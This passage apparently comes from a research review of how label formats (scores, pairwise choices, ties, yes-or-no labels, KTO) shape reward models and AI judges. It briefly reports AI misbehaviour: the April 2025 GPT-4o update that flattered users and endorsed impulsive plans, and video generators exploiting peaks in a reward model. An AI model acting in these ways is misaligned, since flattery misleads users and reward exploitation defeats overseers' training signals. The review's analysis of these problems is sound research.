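With $\theta$ set to 5, two equally good videos have a 67% chance of a tie. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss gave many tied pairs clearly different rewards. The one trained with ties kept most of those differences near zero and still separated clear winners from losers. *SoliReward* (2025), also about video, warns that training only on wins and losses can produce isolated peaks of high reward, which a video generator then learns to exploit. It adds pairs of equally good videos to the training data to reduce the problem.

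*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that leaving out the tie option makes a reward model misestimate the strength of preferences, even if raters break ties at random. Raters who break ties by length would also add a bias toward length. A tie option helps only if raters use it, and the AI judges in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment almost never did.

### Scores and choices for the same responses

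*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) was the first close comparison of training on scores and training on choices. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

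The researchers discarded the "neither response is valid" labels, along with pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear average preference. That left 7,118 pairs. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model must give the better of two responses the higher reward.

| Training labels | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
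|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Choices | 91.5% | 80.3% | 97.9% |
| Choices weighted by strength | 92.7% | 83.5% | 96.0% |

The study concludes that the format of the labels matters little if training uses all the information in them. Plain choices did worst on Chat-Hard, which includes many of the misleading pairs that Jeong and colleagues used, but best on Reasoning, which pairs correct with incorrect mathematics and code. This fits the idea that choices carry information about both correctness and style, but the differences are small and the paper reports only one result per setup.

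The study can't test separate presentation, since annotators saw both responses before scoring either. Discarding rejected and evenly matched pairs also probably removed many of the cases where forced choices do the most harm. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently favored one response. The researchers see this as evidence that choices capture finer differences in quality, but a shared taste in style would produce the same result.

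RewardBench also does little to measure how a reward model treats style. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this by varying the length and formatting of right and wrong responses. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, the better response is more elaborate in the Easy part, the styles match in the Normal part, and the worse response is more elaborate in the Hard part. The best reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained on scores and then on choices, reached 94.1% on RewardBench. On RM-Bench it later scored 92.5% on Easy pairs and 43.1% on Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Since it was trained on both formats, it is unclear from this result which was responsible.

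### Yes-or-no labels and resistance to style

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant training result in *RLBFF*. They started from a dataset in which people had written comments on each of two responses to the same prompt. They turned these comments into yes-or-no labels for single responses, then compared those labels with pairwise labels for the same prompts and responses.

One reward model learned to judge only whether a response was helpful. The researchers used a label only if all three annotators agreed. Another reward model learned to judge many specific criteria, such as whether the facts were accurate or the code was readable. An AI model extracted these criteria from the comments, and human checkers agreed with 88.9% of a sample of the extractions.

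| Training labels | RM-Bench Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| Yes or no: helpful | 85.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% |
| Yes or no: many specific criteria | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% |

When both responses had the same style, the reward model trained on choices was about as accurate as the one trained on the single yes-or-no question. But its accuracy fell 25 points from Easy to Hard pairs, compared with 13 for the yes-or-no model. The larger drop therefore came from learning to give style more weight relative to substance, not from a weaker ability to identify correct answers.

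The two approaches differed in more than label format. The yes-or-no labels required unanimous agreement, which probably made them cleaner. The yes-or-no reward models also judged responses by predicting an ordinary word, whereas pairwise reward models usually use a new numerical output trained from scratch. Either difference could affect how well a reward model uses what it learned in earlier training.

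The model trained on many criteria had another advantage because the researchers told it which criterion to apply in each part of the test, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. But when they gave it "accuracy of information" for every part, it still reached 79.6% on Hard pairs. On a small, separate set of human labels about factual accuracy, the pairwise model was slightly ahead, 91.5% to 89.4%, but the difference may be only a couple of pairs.

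Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained a language model with each approach. The model trained with the yes-or-no approach won 55.6% of comparisons on Arena Hard, a benchmark judged by an AI, and the one trained with the pairwise approach won 47.5%. This is weaker evidence about format, because only the yes-or-no reward model in this test generated reasoning before its verdict.

### Conflicting results from images and video

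Studies of generated images and video disagree about which labels are better for training. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators compare videos and score each one from 1 to 5. At every amount of training data, reward models trained on the comparisons predicted preferences between videos more accurately than those trained on the scores. Testing on preferences may favor training on comparisons, as in Bansal and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment.

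Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, found the opposite for images. They trained one reward model on five-point scores and another on choices between images, then used each to train an image generator. The score-based model led to images with finer texture and fewer visible faults, so they used scores in their final system. They argue that scores record how good an image is, while choices record only which is better.

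The report supports this with example images for three prompts and gives no measurements. The annotators also followed different instructions, although the report describes the two datasets as differing only in format. Annotators who scored images rated quality and realism, while those who chose between images had to consider first whether the image matched the prompt. Images and videos rarely have a single correct answer, so neither study can show which kind of label better reflects factual correctness.

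### KTO and unpaired labels

Developers can also train a language model directly on labels, without a separate reward model. The best-known method for pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single responses labeled good or bad. It is named after the psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it.

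KTO calculates how much more likely the model in training is to write a response than the original model was:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)}.$$

KTO then compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the original overall. Apart from adjustable weights, the loss is $1-\sigma(k(r-z_0))$ for a good response and $1-\sigma(k(z_0-r))$ for a bad one, where $k$ is a constant. The reference point takes the place of the second response in a pairwise comparison. If both Westphalia answers say 1658 and a rater marks both as bad, KTO makes both less likely, whereas DPO must favor one.

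KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO. It still solved 50.0% when trained on only one response per prompt, which halved the data.

These results show that training can work without pairs, but not that people give better labels when they judge responses one at a time. Most of the data came from preference datasets, and the researchers labeled each winner good and each loser bad. A wrong answer that had beaten another wrong answer would therefore have counted as good. Even the version with one response per prompt used labels that came from preferences.

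The loss can affect presentation even when the labels are the same. When the researchers skipped the usual earlier training on example responses, DPO made responses much longer, while KTO kept their length about the same. So a developer who sees a model become wordier can't assume the raters wanted longer answers.

A model trained with KTO also learns little from examples whose rewards are already extreme. This may protect it from some mistaken labels, such as a pass for an answer to which it assigns very low probability. But it may also keep the model from learning correct answers that are hard to learn, and it does not protect against a persuasive wrong answer that the model already rates as fairly likely.

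### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, a few days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses.

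OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. But it also lists changes to memory and fresher data, and says only that each change "may have played a part". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

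The episode is good evidence that judging one response at a time doesn't by itself stop a model from learning to please people. It doesn't show that thumbs ratings are worse than comparisons, because OpenAI hasn't published a version of the update trained on comparisons by the same users, and its account doesn't give the format of the main reward signal. A thumbs-up also means that a user liked a response, not that they judged it correct.

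Comparisons didn't prevent the release either. OpenAI tests new models on a small share of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. It says these tests looked favorable overall, but it doesn't report the side-by-side preferences separately. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response.

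### When preferences beat biased ratings

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines mathematically when choices are better for training than scores. In its setting, a system learns which action to take in each situation, much as a language model learns which response to give to each prompt. Each action has a true reward, which people's ratings distort.

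When the average rating is the square of the true reward, two poor responses with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, which makes it harder to detect. The error of a system trained on $n$ such ratings shrinks only as fast as $1/n^{1/4}$ in the worst case. If the system is instead trained on $n$ choices between responses, and those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model without distortion, the error shrinks as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At these rates, halving the error would take about 16 times as many ratings, but only 4 times as many choices.

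The advantage of choices over ratings depends on the assumption that bias affects only ratings. When Ji and colleagues applied the same bias to both formats in a simple case with two actions, choices had no provable advantage, and learning from ratings took fewer samples unless the ratings were extremely noisy. However, the rewards in that case differed by at most 1 point, so under the Bradley-Terry model people would choose the better action at most 73% of the time. Choices could still work better when people compare more precisely than that, as they did in some of Shah and colleagues' experiments.

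Both results also assume that the bias never reverses the true order, so a better response always gets a higher average rating. Ji and colleagues consider this realistic and necessary, because otherwise even unlimited ratings could lead to the wrong action. But the bias in their model depends only on a response's true reward, so two equally wrong answers must get the same average rating, even if one sounds more confident. If raters score a long, confident "1658" above a bare "1648", the assumption fails, and the theory no longer gives a reason to prefer either format.

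## Formats that combine comparison with separate scores

In pairwise comparison, unlike absolute scoring, the rater sees a second response and has to choose between the two. Mixed formats introduce only one of these differences, so they can help show which one affects the labels. They also give developers more formats to choose from.

### Marking errors in one translation or two

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to separating the two causes. Professional translators judged machine translations of news in three formats. In *separate marking*, they saw one translation, marked each error, and gave it a category and a severity. In *joint marking*, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the *choice* format, they saw two translations and said which was better,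 or that they were about the same, without marking errors.

The experiment covered Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translation, with five pairs of similarly good systems for each. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between translators can't explain the results.

| | Separate marking | Joint marking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
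| Agreement on the better translation, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation, against separate marking | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

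An agreement score of 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. For English to German, agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.36 when translators saw a second translation, then fell to 0.24 when they chose between the two instead. The improvement came from seeing both translations, not from choosing. However, translators in the choice format also stopped marking errors, and Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer.

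Translators also marked different kinds of error in joint marking. For Chinese to English, major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 in separate marking to 3,027 in joint marking, while minor style errors fell from 3,678 to 1,572. This is evidence against the idea that seeing a rival translation always draws attention to style. Translators had reclassified some style and terminology errors as accuracy errors, but a review of 50 segments (short passages) also found many accuracy errors that they had not marked at all in separate marking. For English to German, the number of major accuracy errors hardly changed.

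The experiment's main weakness is that the translators marked translations separately in 2023 and side by side in 2024, when they had more experience. In 2024 they were also more consistent across translations that they never saw side by side, which could be due to either that experience or a habit they learned from comparing.

Seeing a second translation changed the labels about as much as having to choose between the two did. Separate and joint marking gave the same winner or tie for 64% of pairs, joint marking and choice for 63%, and separate marking and choice for 55%. Nobody repeated a format, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

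Choices still ranked the systems almost as error marking did, with the same order in nine of the ten pairs. But the advantage of choosing may not extend to long responses. For the longest English–German segments, which averaged 129 tokens and were shorter than many AI responses, Song and colleagues report agreement of 0.16 for choices, 0.23 for separate marking and 0.28 for joint marking.

Agreement doesn't show whether the marked errors were real. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) compared the errors marked by less qualified assessors with those marked by expert linguists on 600 English–Russian translations. The assessors found 31.8% of the errors the experts had marked when shown one translation at a time, and 39.3% when shown two. With two, they also made more marks that matched no expert's, but the share of their marks that did match stayed at about 47%. The experts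 had also seen two translations at once, which may have favored assessors who did the same.

Raters in both studies could check every translation against the original text, like a rater who can look up when the Thirty Years' War ended. Seeing a second answer may help less when raters have no source to check against.

### Scoring several texts together

In *RankME*, Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018) had crowdworkers judge short texts that three systems generated from lists of facts. In one format, workers scored a single text on a six-point scale. In another, magnitude estimation, they scored it relative to a reference text with a fixed score, so a text twice as good as the reference got double the number. In the paper's own format, also called RankME, workers gave the same kind of relative scores but rated the competing texts together.

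| Quality judged | Six-point scale | Relative score, one text | Relative scores, several texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The figures measure agreement between different workers' scores, with 1 as the maximum. Informativeness, or whether a text includes the facts on the list, is the closest of the three to correctness. Workers could check it against the list, and their agreement was about the same in every format. Seeing competing texts improved agreement most for naturalness, for which workers had no such standard. This fits the view that the effect of comparison depends on what raters can judge without it.

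For overall quality, most of the improvement came from the new scale (0.41 to 0.60) and the rest from the rival texts (0.60 to 0.68). A study that compares ordinary scores with choices could therefore attribute an improvement to the presence of a second response when a finer scale would also have produced it.

RankME worked much less well when workers judged all three qualities in one task. Reliability was only 0.11 for naturalness and 0.10 for overall quality, and the two sets of scores rose and fell together. Asking about each quality separately, and hiding the list of facts from workers who judged naturalness, almost eliminated that correlation. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also let a general impression affect their answers about facts, so a developer who wants correctness labels should probably ask about correctness in a separate task.

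*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) later used RankME to rank 21 systems, with five texts on screen at a time and ties allowed. Neither study had an independent answer key, so their results concern consistency, not accuracy.

### AI judges that score two responses at once

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested AI judges in three formats that separate the two causes. The judges scored each response alone, scored both in the same prompt, or chose the better one. The table covers two parts of RewardBench: Chat-Hard, whose pairs are often misleading, and Reasoning, which contains mathematics and code. The judges gave their scores or choices without writing an explanation first.

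| Judge | Chat-Hard: scored alone | Scored together | Chosen | Reasoning: scored alone | Scored together | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 87.6% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 36.3% | 77.5% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 50.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% | 44.1% |

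On Chat-Hard, every judge was 9 to 14 points less accurate when it scored the responses together, even though it didn't have to choose between them. Seeing another response can therefore be enough to cause AI judges to make the errors that critics attribute to comparison. On Reasoning, scoring the responses together made three of the four judges more accurate. Joint scoring also helped Singh and colleagues' models select correct programs.

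The effect of choosing between responses depended on the judge. GPT-4o was as accurate on Chat-Hard when it chose as when it scored responses alone, so choosing doesn't always reduce accuracy. The smaller judges chose badly on Reasoning, partly because they didn't write an explanation first. When Llama wrote one before choosing, it chose correctly 78.3% of the time.

### Assessing each response alone, then choosing

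PREPAIR, the method that Jeong and colleagues developed for AI judges, keeps the choice but delays the moment when the judge sees both responses:

1. The judge sees the prompt and response A, and writes a short assessment of A.
2. In a separate call, it sees the prompt and response B, and writes a short assessment of B.
3. It then sees the prompt, both responses and both assessments, and chooses.

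In the paper's example, the prompt asks for the derivative of $2x^2+5x$. One response gives the incorrect answer $2x+5$ in a friendly full sentence, and the other gives only the correct answer, $4x+5$. The judge records the mistake while assessing the friendly response alone, before choosing between the two.

Jeong and colleagues also tested a variant in which the judge writes the same two assessments with both responses in view. These are the accuracies on the misleading pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial:

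| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | Assessments with both in view, then choice | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

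GPT-4o mini gained 10 points from PREPAIR but less than 1 point from the variant. Both methods end with a choice between two visible responses, so the final choice can't explain the difference. This judge's accuracy depends on whether it can see the other response while assessing each one. The same is true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and, to a lesser extent, GPT-4. GPT-4o gained 0.3 points from either method, but it had little to gain. The Llama results are doubtful because the paper lists 61.4% for three different formats.

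Accuracy can also improve without separate viewing. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote down criteria for a good answer before an ordinary comparison, its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, nearly as much as with PREPAIR. Combining the two methods raised it to 58.3%.

On the ordinary responses of MT-Bench, where the answer key consists of human preferences, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of comparison:

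| Judge | Separate scores | Plain comparison | PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

PREPAIR adds a written record of what is wrong with each response. This takes an extra call per response, although a developer can reuse an assessment in later comparisons. PREPAIR can't supply facts the judge lacks. If the judge doesn't have the date of the Peace of Westphalia, for example, it may approve both "1648" and "1658" in its assessments, and can then choose between them only by presentation.

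### Comparisons derived from separate scores

A developer can also count the response with the higher separate score as the winner, without asking the judge to choose. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 nano's scores for 480 responses, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85 out of 1, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the reference. But when its scores for two responses differed, the better response had the higher score 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at scoring them on an absolute scale.

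Those two figures are closer than they look. If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.39 means about 63% of pairs are in the right order. Sood's derived comparisons reach 64% when ties count as half right. Subtracting one score from another adds no information about the responses.

The 84.6% accuracy for responses to the same prompt is also fragile. It covers 26 pairs, excluding 23 ties. In 18 of the 26, one response came from a deliberately unhelpful model. The judge got all 18 right, but only 4 of the other 8.

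The useful addition is calibration. With a small set of trusted labels, a developer can learn how often a given lead in score corresponds to a real win. Sood's fitted curve for a lead of $D$ is

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4.26D}},$$

so a lead of 0.1 means a 60% chance and a lead of 0.5 an 89% chance. The curve may stop being valid when the prompts or the style of the responses change. Derived comparisons also give the rater no chance to notice that two answers contradict each other.

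### Finer scores from a judge's probabilities

Some ties disappear if a developer averages the grades an AI judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench as a whole from 84.0% to 88.0%. The same kind of averaging raised the accuracy of its pairwise choices from 89.7% to 90.5%. The gap between the formats shrank from 5.7 points to 2.5, which suggests that more than half of it came from discarding information about the judge's probabilities rather than from showing the responses separately.

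Lengthening the scale alone didn't reduce ties. GPT-4o's most probable grades tied in 17% of pairs on a 9-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. Asking for an explanation before the score often lowered accuracy, because the judge then became nearly certain of one grade. Llama's accuracy with averaged scores was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* tested the same averaging on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers to hard questions. It raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 59% to 69% but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 61% to 43%, so a developer has to test it on each judge. An alternative is to ask the judge whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked for both judges, with accuracies of 67% and 69%. But these probabilities bunch near 0 and 1, so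 they are less useful for showing how good a response is.

Finer scores also let through small biases that rounding would hide, so a judge's preference for confident answers will decide more pairs.

### Ties, rejections and a few absolute scores

A tie option lets raters avoid inventing a difference. The translators in Song and colleagues' experiment used it readily, unlike many AI judges. A tie option can also appear to reduce accuracy on a benchmark where every pair has a winner, because a tie can never earn full credit. On RewardBench, which is built this way, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.2% when Wang and colleagues gave it a tie option, and to 70.0% with a five-point preference scale.

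A "both bad" option adds information that a tie lacks, if the developer stores "both bad" votes separately from ties. The developer can also ask the rater after each choice whether the preferred answer is correct. If it isn't, the other answer is unlikely to be acceptable either, assuming the choice was sound. If it is, the rater still hasn't judged whether the other answer is correct. Both methods depend on the rater noticing errors.

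A few absolute scores can also provide a reference point for a whole ranking. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explains that ratings can be cheaper than comparisons and quickly establish an item's rough level. If comparisons connect items A, B, C and D, a new rating of B also changes the estimates for the other three. For example, if experts find that model B's answers are mostly correct, models that usually beat B are probably adequate too. This inference fails if those models won by writing longer answers.

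### Matching formats to purposes

The table lists the best-supported format for each purpose. Its evidence on human raters comes mainly from translation, so it may not apply to raters who have nothing to check an answer against.

| Purpose | Raters | Format | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting single answers | People | Mark errors in each answer, with a second answer in view | Human data: Song and colleagues; Popov and colleagues |
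| Accepting single answers | AI judges | Separate verdicts, after a test on known answers | AI judges: Remeli and Hardt, who found one judge that passed 91% of attempted answers |
| Ranking models | People | Choices with a tie option | Human data: Song and colleagues |
| Ranking models | AI judges | Choices, mainly when the judge knows few of the answers | AI judges: Remeli and Hardt |
| Labelling training pairs | People | Mark errors in both answers side by side, and allow ties and rejections | Human data on agreement only, from Song and colleagues; no test of training |
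| Labelling training pairs | AI judges | Assess each answer alone, then choose | AI judges: Jeong and colleagues; no test of training |
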